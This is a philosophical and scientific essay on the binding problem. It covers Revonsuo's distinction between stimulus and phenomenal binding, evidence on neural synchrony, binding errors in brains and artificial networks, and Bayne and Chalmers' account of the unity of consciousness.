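# Stimulus binding, phenomenal binding and the unity of consciousness

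## Two problems that are both called binding

In neuroscience, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, "binding" means the joining of information that a system has processed in separate places. Some cells in the visual cortex respond mainly to colour, others to motion or to the angle of an edge, but a person watching a bus go by sees one red moving thing. The word is fairly recent, but Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, trace the puzzle to Immanuel Kant, who thought the mind must somehow relate the things it experiences to one another, and to the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how parts of the visual field come to look as if they belong together. Researchers now use the word for two problems. The first is how a system keeps track of which features go with which object. The second is how those features come to appear together in a single experience.

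Feature binding is the representation of separately processed features as belonging to one object. A program that only registers individual visual features lacks it. Shown a red square and a blue circle, the program stores the list "red, blue, square, circle". Shown a blue square and a red circle, it stores the same list. Every entry is correct in both cases, but the program cannot tell the scenes apart because it does not record which colour goes with which shape. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* credits the classic illustration of this kind to Frank Rosenblatt, who built early artificial neural networks.

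The ambiguity grows quickly. With three colours and three shapes, six scenes share one list; with five of each, 120 do. A detector for every combination would remove the ambiguity, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of motion would already require a thousand detectors. It takes fewer resources to tag each feature with its place, so that red on the left goes with square on the left. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman thinks human vision gets much of its feature binding in roughly this way. In *The Binding Problem(s)* (2010), a draft of an article he published in 2013, he points out that people look at one small region at a time, about three regions a second, and that the features they pick up there share a place and a moment.

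Once the program has its pairs, no ambiguity is left, but one can still ask whether there is any experience of the scene at all. For a human, one can also ask why there is one experience containing both shapes rather than one of the square and another of the circle. Feldman calls this the deepest version of the binding problem and thinks contemporary science "has nothing to say about it". He draws a comparison with a large company, which signs contracts and opens factories as a unit although nobody in it has the whole picture, so coherent behaviour does not require unified perception.

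A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase that Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. There is something it is like to taste beer, for example, but not to be a brick. A state is access-conscious, in the philosopher Ned Block's term, when its content is available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. When a driver sees a red light and brakes, the perception of the light is conscious in both senses. Philosophers also imagine "zombies", duplicates of people that have no experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) allows that a zombie's states could still be jointly accessible in Block's sense.

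Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or silicon chips carry it out. Its defenders can accept that pairing colours with shapes is not enough for experience and still hold that some richer organisation is. The philosopher John Searle attacks a related but cruder view, "Strong AI", which he defines in *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995) as the claim that the mind is just a computer program.

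### Revonsuo's distinction

The terms for the two problems come from Antti Revonsuo, a consciousness researcher at the University of Turku. His paper *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* (1999) begins with rival descriptions of "the binding problem". The neurobiologist Semir Zeki had described it, without reference to consciousness, as the problem in visual physiology of how to determine whether the same stimulus, or a different one, is activating different cells. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had started from experience. He wrote that perceiving a thing through several senses engages widely separated parts of the brain, yet our experience of reality is "not parcellated at all", and he wanted to know how the brain produces this unified experience from fragments.

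Revonsuo gives the two problems different names. Stimulus-related binding, or stimulus binding, is "any neural processing that represents stimulus unity", whether or not the processing is conscious. Stimulus unity is the unity of the physical object, which the brain has to recover. Consciousness-related binding, or phenomenal binding, is whatever in the brain produces unified experience, even though the mechanisms for colour, movement, sound and touch are scattered across the cortex. The two may coincide in ordinary waking perception, but they need not. Revonsuo cites synchronised responses to objects in the brains of anaesthetised animals as stimulus binding without phenomenal binding, and dreams as phenomenal binding without stimulus binding.

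Feature binding does not correspond exactly to either stimulus binding or phenomenal binding. In a dream of a red ball, colour and shape are bound although no ball is present, so feature binding can occur without a stimulus whose unity the brain could recover. Phenomenal binding, as Revonsuo defines it, is a narrower problem than why brains have experiences at all. He assumes that they do and asks which mechanisms unify those experiences.

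As far as Revonsuo could tell, only one earlier author, John Smythies, had clearly distinguished the two problems. In two works from 1994, Smythies called them "BP1" and "BP2". BP1 is the question of how neural networks build up the information that there is one object, with the right colour in the right shape and both moving together. Smythies saw no particular difficulty in it. BP2 is the question "How do the brain mechanisms actually construct the phenomenal object?", which he considered entirely separate. The two men agree on little else about the mind. Revonsuo later listed Smythies among the theorists who place consciousness outside the brain, a view Revonsuo rejects, so accepting the distinction does not commit anyone to a particular theory of what consciousness is.

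### Why the levels matter

Separating the two problems does not clear up every confusion, and Revonsuo also distinguishes three levels at which one can describe integration. At the phenomenal level, one describes the contents of experience and how they unite or separate. At the neural level, one asks how single cells form functional groups. At the cognitive level, one asks how the outputs of many specialised, unconscious processing modules become one representation that perception, recognition and memory can use.

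A disagreement between Searle and two neuroscientists shows the confusion that arises when both problems are called binding. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) proposed that attention briefly links the neurons concerned with a single object by making them fire in a loosely synchronised rhythm, probably between 40 and 70 times a second. They described the binding problem as "the problem of how these neurons temporarily become active as a unit". Searle, who found the same words in a later book by Francis Crick, replied that this was only "one possible approach to solving the binding problem". He thought the problem was to explain the unified experience of an object.

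According to Revonsuo, Crick and Koch stated the problem at the neural level and Searle stated it at the phenomenal level. The difference affects what counts as a solution. If the binding problem is how neurons form a group, a good account of synchrony solves it by definition. But if the problem is how experience is unified, synchrony is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and it may be false, or true but insufficient. Searle thought that even a perfect correlation would not be an explanation, just as knowing that cars move when hydrocarbons oxidise under the bonnet does not explain how the wheels turn. *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness* makes a similar objection to theories based on synchrony and attention, arguing that such mechanisms might sort out which features belong to which object without fully explaining why the features appear unified in visual consciousness.

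Revonsuo holds that neural and cognitive findings matter to the study of consciousness to the extent that researchers can connect them with integration in experience.

### Six ways of holding together

That requires describing the integration itself, and Revonsuo finds at least six kinds. His running example is a swallowtail butterfly crossing a meadow.

Spatial grouping combines the patches of light from the butterfly into one form, following the regularities the Gestalt psychologists described, such as nearness, similarity and common movement. It fails in apperceptive agnosia, in which patients have elementary visual sensations but do not seem to see solid forms or surfaces. They may guess what a thing is from its colour or texture, and an onlooker may think they are blind.

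Property binding joins colour, texture and motion to form, as in the example of the red square and the blue circle. Healthy people make binding errors when they have too little time to attend. In experiments by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt in 1982, subjects reported seeing combinations of colour and form that were not in the display. Similarly, Feldman mentions that people who look briefly at a scatter of Ps and Qs see an R that is not there about 10% of the time, presumably because they join the tail of a Q to a P. People with complete cerebral achromatopsia see no colour at all, which suggests that the features are fairly independent of one another to begin with.

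Part binding fits the wings to the body. It breaks down in some cases of prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces. One patient could see eyes, nose and mouth clearly but said "they just don't add up". Semantic-conceptual binding connects the finished shape with knowledge, so that a person sees a butterfly and not just a coloured outline. People with semantic dementia typically see well enough but can place an object only in the broadest category, such as "an animal". A milder form of this happens in dreams, where it can remain unclear who or what a figure is.

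Location binding gives the butterfly a position relative to the viewer and to other things. A patient with Balint's syndrome, or with the related condition called dorsal simultanagnosia, may recognise the swallowtail but be unable to point to it or say where it is. Space seems to shrink to the one object the patient is attending to. The last kind, event binding, keeps an object the same object while it moves and changes. A patient with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, sees the world as a series of still photographs. Things keep their identity from one still to the next, but the patient cannot see them move.

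The kinds of binding on Revonsuo's list are hard to sort into computational and experiential ones. Each involves a job one could specify for a machine, such as assigning positions to objects, but he identifies its failure largely by what the world is like for the patient. Researchers in vision often do the same. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* defends the reality of the problem by citing cases where people perceive the wrong pairings of colour and movement, and it describes questions about visual binding as questions about why things look as they do. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* comes closer to separating the two kinds, since it treats binding across space, features and senses as a set of functional problems and the phenomenal problem as distinct from all of them.

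The listed failures also differ in whether they break the unity of consciousness. Someone who sees an illusory red circle is wrong about the stimulus, but the circle looks as unified as any real one, so stimulus binding has failed while phenomenal binding is intact. In the prosopagnosic patient, by contrast, the experience itself lacks unity.

### One object and one world

All six kinds mainly concern what Revonsuo calls local unity, in which an object appears as a coherent set of features in a particular place. He contrasts it with global unity, in which everything a person experiences at a moment forms a single world with the person's own body at its centre. In the example of the coloured shapes, local unity gives a red square and a blue circle, and global unity puts both in the same experience, along with the hum of the projector and the pressure of the chair. None of the six disorders,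 as Revonsuo describes them, leaves a patient with two experienced worlds.

It is unclear how far an explanation of one problem would apply to the other. Searle hoped that visual binding might show on a small scale how the whole brain produces a unified field of experience. Revonsuo expects there to be many partly independent binding mechanisms. If he is right, an account of how colour is bound to shape could fail to explain why we experience a single world. Some researchers doubt that we do experience a single world. Zeki and his colleague Andreas Bartels hold that separate visual systems each generate their own "microconsciousness", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett regards the unity of consciousness as an illusion. Revonsuo and Newman reply to Dennett that the illusion would then need to be explained.

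### Where *Inner Presence* puts consciousness

In 1999 the three levels were levels of description, but Revonsuo makes a stronger claim in *Inner Presence* (2006). In the opening chapter, he distinguishes scientists' descriptions from the levels of organisation that exist in nature regardless, such as molecules, cells and organs. He proposes that consciousness is itself such a level, "the phenomenal level of organization in the brain", and that non-conscious neural mechanisms constitute it, much as non-living organelles constitute a living cell.

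Revonsuo does not say precisely which level this is. A review of the book, posted by Baars (2007) under the title *The Science of Consciousness*, quotes him as placing the counterpart of experience "at some higher level of physiological organization and description". In *Biological naturalism and biological realism*, Revonsuo (2018) still refers to "higher-level neurophysiological processes". He had earlier compared the search for this level to the history of research on respiration. Some biologists located respiration in the lungs and others in the blood before it was found to take place in individual cells.

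The book is more definite about structure. According to passages in the same review, the phenomenal level rests on a bounded coordinate system centred on the self, whose regions can take on qualities such as colour. The brain is conscious whenever this system is running, and only then. This amounts to a proposal about global unity, in which the square and the circle share an experience because they occupy regions of one inner space.

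*Inner Presence* also gives a reason to expect the two kinds of binding to be separable. Revonsuo distinguishes what constitutes a thing from what causes it. DNA cannot exist without nucleotides, but it could exist without cell division, because a chemist might synthesise it. He holds that sensory processing is related to experience as cell division is to DNA. If so, recovering an object's unity from the light it reflects may cause a unified percept without being part of that percept.

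Revonsuo imagines a "Dream Catcher" test of whether science has identified the constituents. One team reconstructs a sleeper's dream as an animation using only brain data, without drawing on known correlations between brain activity and experience. Another team makes an animation from the dreamer's reports, and independent judges try to match the two. Mudrik and Lamy (2007), reviewing the book, agree that success would be a tremendous achievement but deny that it would refute dualism, since a dualist could say that mind and brain merely run in perfect parallel. They add that the mechanism Revonsuo finds most promising is still neural synchronisation.

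Revonsuo's position leaves little room for computational functionalism. He argues that an algorithm that turns light intensity into perceived brightness exactly as people do would treat the experience as a black box and, when run on computer hardware, would be a very different kind of mechanism from the one in the brain. But this conclusion depends on the premise that consciousness is a biological phenomenon. Revonsuo adopts that premise at the outset as a working hypothesis, calls it philosophically controversial, and does not derive it from anything about binding.

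## Evidence that feature binding and consciousness come apart

Whether the two kinds of binding can occur separately is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to look for feature binding in an unconscious brain without some idea of how brains bind features.

In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2010) divides feature binding into two tasks, selection and tagging. When someone looks at a grey donkey carrying a child in a blue jacket, the visual system has to select the right features, putting grey with the donkey and blue with the jacket. It also has to tag them, which means keeping the selected features together as a unit that later stages of processing can use. Selection can fail while tagging works. In Treisman and Schmidt's experiments, a subject who glimpsed a blue T and a brown R might report a brown T, having matched the letter with the wrong colour but still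 bound the two into a unit.

### Synchrony and its rivals

The best-known theory of tagging is binding by synchrony, which von der Malsburg and Schneider put forward in 1986 and which underlies Crick and Koch's proposal. It holds that when someone sees a red square and a green circle, the neurons for red and squareness fire together, and those for green and circularity fire together at a different moment. Researchers usually put the rhythm of this firing at around 40 Hz, in the gamma range. Each cycle then lasts about 25 milliseconds, and more than one object could be tagged within it.

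Early recordings were encouraging. Gray, König and colleagues (1989), in *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization*, showed that neurons in separate columns of the cortex can synchronise, and that the synchrony depends on global properties of the stimulus. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, reports that it was stronger for one long bar of light than for two shorter ones. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, a later defence of the theory, reports that when two overlapping contours move in different directions, the neurons they activate split into two groups. Each group fires in synchrony, with no fine correlation between the two.

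Roelfsema, a neuroscientist who worked on some of the early studies in favour of synchrony, now thinks synchrony has nothing to do with binding. Gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, but the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and to its legs can be centimetres apart in the human visual cortex. Delays between areas are also a problem, because neurons in the second visual area fire about 3 milliseconds after the neurons in the first that drive them. Four such delays in a row would add up to 12 milliseconds, about half a cycle at 40 Hz, so neurons at the two ends of the chain would fire at opposite points in the cycle.

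In the most direct test, monkeys had to mentally follow a curve from the point they were looking at to a red circle at the far end, while ignoring a second curve nearby. If synchrony marks which features belong to the same object, neurons responding to two parts of the same curve should synchronise more than neurons responding to different curves, but they did not. Gamma synchrony did not appear. Some slower synchrony did, but it was very weak (a correlation of about 0.01), just as strong between different curves as within one, and absent in one monkey.

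However, neurons responding to the curve the monkey was following fired more than neurons responding to the other one, and the increase spread gradually along the curve. Roelfsema concludes that the brain tags an object by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that code its features, which he identifies with paying attention to the object. There is some causal evidence that the later, enhanced response matters. When experimenters silenced the primary visual cortex of mice just after its initial response, the mice could still detect a striped pattern on plain grey but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. This kind of tagging works for only one object at a time.

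Other recent reviews mostly argue against synchrony too. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, call it largely refuted, but on the same grounds as Roelfsema, so their verdict is not independent. Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, add that gamma rhythms vary strongly with the contrast and size of the stimulus, and seem weaker and less consistent in humans than in cats. They also note that much of the original evidence came from anaesthetised animals shown artificial patterns. In awake animals under natural conditions, gamma synchrony is often weak, intermittent or absent.

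### Binding without consciousness

Eckhorn, who made some of the first recordings of synchrony, notes that the 1988 and 1989 findings came from anaesthetised cats and that recordings from awake monkeys came later. Revonsuo argues that the anaesthetised animals had no conscious state that could be unified, so the synchrony found in them could not reflect the unity of consciousness.

The argument was stronger in 1999 than it is now. If synchrony is not how brains bind features, then finding it under anaesthesia does not show that the cats were binding anything. The recordings may still satisfy Revonsuo's definition of stimulus binding, since the cortex responded differently to one bar and to two, but that would only be grouping edges, not pairing colours with shapes. *More Gamma More Predictions*, a review of gamma synchrony, notes that the synchrony occurs in both awake and anaesthetised animals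 but that anaesthesia reduces the effect of context on firing rates. One such effect is the stronger response to a figure than to its background. If the firing-rate theory is right, anaesthesia might therefore weaken binding along with consciousness, and the recordings would not show that binding can occur without consciousness.

Blindsight may provide better evidence. After damage to the visual cortex, people with blindsight can respond to things in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge and colleagues (2004) tested one such patient, GY. They cued him to a location in his blind field where a stimulus might appear and asked him to judge the stimulus's orientation. He answered faster when the cue was correct and was no less accurate, so he was not just answering less carefully. The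 paper concludes that attention may be necessary for visual awareness but is not sufficient for it.

Bayne cites this work as evidence that blindsight patients can bind simple features unconsciously. It doesn't quite show that. GY had to judge one feature of one stimulus, and a system that had registered only the orientation could have done so. A test of binding would show two objects in the blind field, say a red vertical bar and a green horizontal one, and ask whether the patient could tell that scene from the one with the colours exchanged. The result does matter in another way, though. Roelfsema suggests that the spread of enhanced firing may partly be the process by which objects reach awareness, which would tie binding closely to consciousness. GY is a problem for any simple version of that idea, since attention improved his processing of a stimulus without making him aware of it. (His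 attention was to a place, however, and Roelfsema's theory concerns attention to objects.)

Bayne's other evidence comes from priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to process. A word can do this even when people are not aware of having seen it. Patients with unilateral neglect fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. A word flashed on that side can still help them process an associated word on the other side, although the first word does not seem to enter consciousness. Bayne argues that "dog" could not prime related words unless the brain had bound its parts into a representation of that word. This is a good argument as far as it goes, because "dog" and "god" contain the same letters, so a list of letters would not distinguish them.

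Priming by a neglected word such as "dog" may demonstrate only an easy kind of binding, however. Roelfsema distinguishes groupings that are hard-wired in the visual system, with neurons that respond to a familiar combination, from groupings that the visual system has to form on the spot. A practised reader could well have detectors for common words. The priming would then show that familiar combinations can register unconsciously, but not whether the brain can pair an arbitrary colour with an arbitrary shape without awareness. As is usual in such studies, researchers also infer the absence of experience from the absence of a report. Someone who thinks we can experience more than we can access could say that the neglected word was conscious but unavailable.

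Even so, priming is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. It counts against the assumption that features must be conscious before the brain can bind them, which Bayne finds in Crick and Koch's early work.

### Unified experience without a unified stimulus

The opposite case is easier to establish because most people experience it every night in dreams. Revonsuo points out that the objects and people in dreams mostly look as unified as the ones we see when awake. As with the dreamed red ball, feature binding still takes place even though there is no outside object.

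Revonsuo's other example, the random-dot stereogram, is more useful in a laboratory. It looks like a random scatter of dots until the viewer fuses the images from the two eyes in the right way, and then a solid three-dimensional figure stands out from the page. Neither eye's image contains the figure's outline. The figure does have some basis in the stimulus, because matching regions in the two images are shifted slightly sideways, and the brain uses this shift to work out depth. But there is no solid object there, and the same dots can produce two very different experiences. Researchers can therefore hold the stimulus constant and see what changes in the brain.

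Revonsuo and colleagues (1997), in *The neural generation of a unified illusion in human vision*, did this with an autostereogram, a stereogram that needs only one printed image. They recorded electrical activity from 20 scalp electrodes in eight subjects. They measured power between 36 and 44 Hz, reasoning that a scalp electrode can pick up a 40 Hz rhythm only if a very large number of neurons are firing in step. They also measured two slower bands, 8–13 Hz and 13–20 Hz.

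In one part of the experiment, subjects looked steadily at the stereogram, sometimes seeing only dots and sometimes seeing the figure. The two conditions did not differ significantly in any of the three bands. In the other part, subjects started with the dots, tried to fuse them, and pressed a button as soon as they saw the figure clearly. In the control condition, they fused a pattern that contained no figure. Compared with the control, 40 Hz power rose over the back of the head and over the right parietal and temporal regions between 500 and 300 milliseconds before the button press. The slower bands did not change.

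Revonsuo concluded that synchrony helps to build the unified percept but does not sustain it. Seeing the finished figure is a very different experience from seeing dots, so something in the brain must differ between the two for as long as the experience lasts. The 40 Hz rhythm did not differ for that long, so it cannot be what the experience directly consists in. One possible reply is that steady viewing involves no binding, because the dots are already organised. Revonsuo accepted that this might be so, but thought it only made the question of what state the brain is in at that point more pressing.

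The experiment's logic is sound, but with only eight subjects, its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. If gamma synchrony extends over only a few millimetres, a lasting difference might also be too local for scalp electrodes to detect. The rise in synchrony is hard to interpret too, because the researchers timed it from the button press and not from the experience. People take a few hundred milliseconds to press a button after seeing something, so the figure may have appeared during the rise or even slightly before it. The rise might also reflect the subject recognising the figure as the thing to report. Revonsuo raised this worry about an earlier study, in which a 40 Hz response to real and illusory triangles might have reflected the detection of a target. The experiment makes it plausible that building a percept and having one involve different neural events,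 but it does not show which events those are.

### Does consciousness need feature binding?

A further question is whether we can be conscious of unbound features. Treisman thought not. She wrote that we can talk about a colour in the abstract, but "it seems impossible to even imagine free-floating shapes, colours, or sizes". She allowed that the brain may bind features wrongly, so the brown T is not a counterexample to her view.

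Bayne uses the term "binding constraint" for the claim that perceptual features cannot enter consciousness until the brain has bound them into objects. If it is true, the mechanisms of consciousness must come after those of feature binding, and the smallest possible visual experience is of an object rather than a bare colour. Bayne finds the constraint very plausible for vision but is unsure how to apply it to other kinds of experience, because it is unclear what their features are. The features of a sound might be its pitch, volume and timbre. The unpleasantness, location and painful quality of a pain may or may not be three separate features.

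He also gives two possible counterexamples. Free-floating anxiety does not seem to attach to any part of the body, or to the body as a whole. Smells lack the rich spatial structure of visual experience, and it is not obvious what binding them into objects would involve. Neither example is decisive, because anxiety may not be a perceptual feature at all, and someone who smells coffee might be said to experience an object of a sort. People with apperceptive agnosia have visual sensations but apparently do not experience solid forms. This is arguably a harder case for the constraint, because it arises within vision. A defender of the constraint would have to say that a patch of colour in a place counts as a bound object, which makes the constraint much easier to satisfy.

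Bayne settles for a weaker claim, that most kinds of perceptual feature are conscious only as parts of bound percepts. He thinks this refutes Zeki and Bartels, who hold that binding brings together separate microconsciousnesses of colour, motion and shape. If they were right, Bayne argues, these features should be able to occur on their own in the stream of consciousness, and they do not seem to. On his view, there are generally no perceptual experiences before binding for it to combine.

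Zeki and Bartels could reply that people can report only the bound experience, so nobody would report a brief experience of red on its own. That reply protects their theory but makes it hard to test. They could also appeal to patients who have lost the ability to see colour or motion but kept the rest of their vision. But losing one feature does not show that the others were ever conscious in isolation, and Scholte and de Haan report that the classic "pure" cases typically had other visual deficits that researchers overlooked. Bayne's argument does not apply to larger units, and he needs separate arguments for his view that the parts of an experience are conscious only within the whole.

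### Binding in artificial networks

Artificial networks face the same ambiguity as the program in the previous section that stored "red, blue, square, circle". Suppose a network represents each feature as a list of numbers, or vector, and each scene as the sum of its feature vectors. Let *r*, *b*, *s* and *c* be the vectors for red, blue, square and circle. A red square with a blue circle gives *r + s + b + c*, and so does a blue square with a red circle. A researcher could read off every feature from the total, but not which colour goes with which shape. Now suppose the network first combines each colour with its shape by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, written *r ⊗ s*. The two scenes become *r ⊗ s + b ⊗ c* and *b ⊗ s + r ⊗ c*. The difference between them is *(r − b) ⊗ (s − c)*, which is never zero if the two colours have different vectors and the two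 shapes do too.

Showing that a network's activity contains information about colour and about shape isn't enough to show that the network binds them. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, argues that most research has asked whether individual features can be decoded and reused, which leaves it unclear whether models represent combinations or just unstructured bags of features. They propose a "binding score" based on the angles between the sets of directions in which a network encodes different concepts, and check it with probes trained to read information out of the network.

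Some networks solve part of the binding problem by labelling locations. Roelfsema describes an image-segmentation network whose layers extract increasingly abstract features in a forward pass, ending with categories such as "person" or "bicycle". A feedback pass then uses these categories to label the pixels that belong to each one. The basic version gives three cyclists the same label, but related networks give each cyclist a separate label. Roelfsema thinks this resembles how feedback in the brain may enhance the response to a single object.

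Networks also make binding errors. When Roelfsema asked DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe, it produced a blue giraffe and a red zebra. The mistake resembles reporting a brown T, and it shows that a network can have all the right features and still pair them wrongly. DALL·E 2 is now several generations old, so the example doesn't show what current systems can do.

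Scholte and de Haan argue that the success of deep networks suggests the binding problem may arise only from assuming that vision separates features in the first place. Many neurons respond to several features at once, and features tend to occur together in nature. Roelfsema and Thomas Serre replied that perceiving objects generally requires binding. In a second paper, also called *Beyond binding* (2026), Scholte and de Haan narrowed the disagreement. They still hold that the brain can usually read combinations directly from overlapping populations of neurons, but they accept that it needs explicit binding when ordinary regularities fail, as in clutter or camouflage, or when a task requires judging how things are related.

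None of these authors infers from a network's ability to bind features that it has experiences. Revonsuo warned against the inference in 1999, writing that if researchers study binding in neural network simulations, "we have no reason to believe that phenomenal consciousness is involved". He seems right that binding does not show consciousness, since the multiplication described above pairs colours with shapes and a person could do it with a pencil. But the fact that a simulation binds features is not a reason to believe that it lacks experiences either, and anyone who wants to deny that it has them will need another argument. Revonsuo mentions the simulations alongside the anaesthetised animals, but in the animals' case the anaesthetic was an independent reason to think them unconscious.

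## What it is for experiences to be unified

Most of the evidence so far concerns the features of single objects. Someone who hears a bird sing while her shoulder aches seems to have a single experience that includes both the song and the pain, even though she does not experience them as features of one object. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness*, look for a sense of "unified" in which the claim that all of a person's experiences are unified is neither trivial nor obviously false.

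### Objects, spaces and subjects

Two experiences have objectual unity when a person experiences them as directed at the same object. The object need not exist, as with the dreamed red ball. Having the same cause is not enough. If I see a car but hear its engine as coming from somewhere behind me, I see and hear the same car, but nothing in my experience connects the sight with the sound. Most pairs of experiences lack objectual unity, so it cannot be what unifies all of them.

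Spatial unity covers more experiences. I see the car as to the left of a tree, and hear a siren as further off than either. But melancholy and thoughts about philosophy do not seem to be anywhere in particular. Two experiences have subject unity whenever they belong to the same subject at the same time. Subject unity therefore covers all of a subject's experiences at a given time, but because this is true by definition, we learn nothing about consciousness from it.

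Bayne and Chalmers settle on subsumptive unity. Two experiences have it when a single experience subsumes, or includes, both. The subject's total conscious state is the experience that subsumes all the others. Its contents don't have to be consistent or fit together in any interesting way.

Apart from subject unity, each of these kinds of unity has an access version and a phenomenal version. If I see a red square and can report it as a red square, not just report redness and squareness separately, my perceptions of the colour and the shape have objectual access unity. If the redness and the squareness look to me like aspects of one thing, they have objectual phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers identify Revonsuo's two binding problems with the problems of explaining these two kinds of unity. They describe the access problem as a sort of engineering problem, which one could solve without solving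 the phenomenal one.

This makes the phenomenal problem narrower than Revonsuo made it, since his phenomenal binding was also supposed to produce a single experienced world containing both the birdsong and the pain. Bayne later used the terms differently. In *Phenomenal Unity*, a chapter of his 2010 book, the "phenomenal binding problem" is how everything a person experiences at a given moment comes to occur within one conscious state. He adds that people with visual agnosia, who fail to see features as belonging to one object, still experience those features together. I will use "phenomenal unity" and "access unity" for the general, subsumptive kind.

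### Sperling's letters

Two access-conscious mental states, one with the content P and the other with the content Q, are access-unified if the conjunction "P and Q" is also available for report, reasoning and control. Someone who sees a book and feels a pain can usually use the two contents together, for example by looking in the book for a remedy. The states are access-unified even if she doesn't use the conjunction, as long as she could.

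Two states are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both together, and this includes what it is like to have each.

Access unity fails if there is a bottleneck. If P and Q each carry nearly as much information as the channel can hold, either can get through but the two together cannot. Bayne and Chalmers think this happened in an experiment the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. After the letters had vanished, a tone indicated which row to report. Subjects got about 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. When they were asked for the whole display, they got only about 4.5 of the twelve.

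The subjects did not know in advance which row they would have to report, so about ten of the twelve letters (3.3 from each of three rows) must have been available when the tone sounded. But they could report far fewer than ten. If P is the content of the top row and Q is the content of the middle row, then P and Q were each available, but their conjunction was not.

It doesn't follow that the subjects' experience was disunified. There was presumably something it was like to see the whole display, whether each of the twelve letters looked sharp or like a hazy patch. Bayne and Chalmers lean towards the view that subjects experience all the letters in detail but can access only a few at a time.

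This reading is contestable, because the subjects may have briefly had access to the whole display and lost it while reporting. Bayne and Chalmers accept that possibility, and reply that a cognitive system could at least work in the way they describe. The mere possibility of such a system is enough to show that access unity is not necessary. But the experiment measured only what Sperling's subjects could report, so it doesn't show that they had a detailed and unified experience of twelve letters. An opponent could say that each letter is sharp in an experience of its own while the experience of the whole display is hazy. Bayne and Chalmers find this view unmotivated, and I think they are right, but the number of letters the subjects reported doesn't rule it out.

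### The unity thesis

The unity thesis is the claim that, necessarily, any set of phenomenal states a subject has at one time is phenomenally unified. Bayne and Chalmers also state it in a more logical form. Let C be the conjunction of all the phenomenal states a subject has at a time, so that a subject is in C exactly when she is in all of them. The thesis is then that C is itself a phenomenal state, which means there is something it is like to be in C.

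The claim that a subject's phenomenal states always combine is substantive because it requires their conjunction to be a phenomenal state too. Anyone who is in all of the states is automatically in their conjunction, but a conjunction of states of one kind need not be a state of that kind. For example, I can be talking with Ann and talking with Ben, but there is no third person I could talk with that would amount to doing both. Beliefs are a closer comparison. Someone can believe P and believe Q without believing their conjunction, and may even believe P in one compartment of her mind and not-P in another. If phenomenal states always combine, they differ from beliefs in this respect.

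The main argument for the thesis is that it is hard to imagine it being false. We can't easily imagine, for example, having a pain and hearing a bird at the same moment without there being something it is like to have both. Bayne and Chalmers don't claim that this proves much, since some possibilities may be beyond our imagination, and they say they are not certain that the thesis is true.

If it is true, several theories of consciousness face a problem. One is the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which holds, roughly, that a mental state is conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable thought that she is in it. A woman could think "I am in pain" and also think "I hear a bird" without thinking "I am in pain and hear a bird". On this theory, both states would then be conscious but their conjunction would not be. People have dozens of experiences at once, and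 it is doubtful that even ordinarily they have a thought that conjoins them all.

Many functionalist theories face the same difficulty. Suppose a representation is conscious if and only if it plays a certain role in controlling thought and behaviour. Then "red on the left" and "green on the right" might each play that role without any representation of both playing it. The bottleneck in Sperling's experiment would be an example.

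### How the theories can reply

A defender of either theory can reject the unity thesis, or say that experiences are usually unified but need not be. She can also change the definition so that a conjunction of conscious states counts as conscious too. Bayne and Chalmers anticipate these replies and object that the last one makes unity true by stipulation. A functionalist might instead drop the requirement about functional role, but she would then give up the attempt to explain consciousness in functional terms.

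Bayne's *The Quilt of Consciousness* also describes some versions of these theories with unity built in. Rosenthal holds that one higher-order thought can take in many states at once, although nothing guarantees that it takes in all of them. Robert Van Gulick holds that a state becomes conscious when the mind recruits it into a globally integrated state. In global workspace theory, contents compete to be broadcast across the brain, and its advocates typically say that only one representation wins at a time. So the unity thesis counts against only those functional accounts that assess each state separately.

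Replying that unity is usual but not necessary also meant giving up much less of the thesis after 2003, because Bayne weakened it. In *The Phenomenal Field*, another chapter of his book, he counts subjects by counting organisms, which for people means counting human beings. He still writes "necessarily", but he denies that the thesis is a conceptual or metaphysical truth, or even one that rests on the laws of nature. He allows that new kinds of surgery might divide a stream of consciousness, and that other species might lose their unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Unity of Consciousness* (revised April 2025) describes the remaining claim as one of biological necessity, meaning that human beings are built so that their simultaneous experiences are unified.

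A functionalist can agree, and say that because of how human brains are built, the states that play the right role always play it together. The 2003 argument described possible subjects in whom such states don't play the role together, and those cases don't conflict with a thesis about actual human beings. The objection therefore depends on the stronger thesis, whose only support is our failure to imagine the alternative.

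### Parts of one experience

Bayne's book also replaces the intuitive notion of subsumption with a more definite one. In *Phenomenal Unity* he argues that experiences are unified because they are parts of a single experience. He individuates experiences by who has them, when, and what they are like. The sweetness and tanginess of a strawberry, for example, are parts of the experience of tasting it, which is part of a larger experience that includes whatever the person is seeing and feeling.

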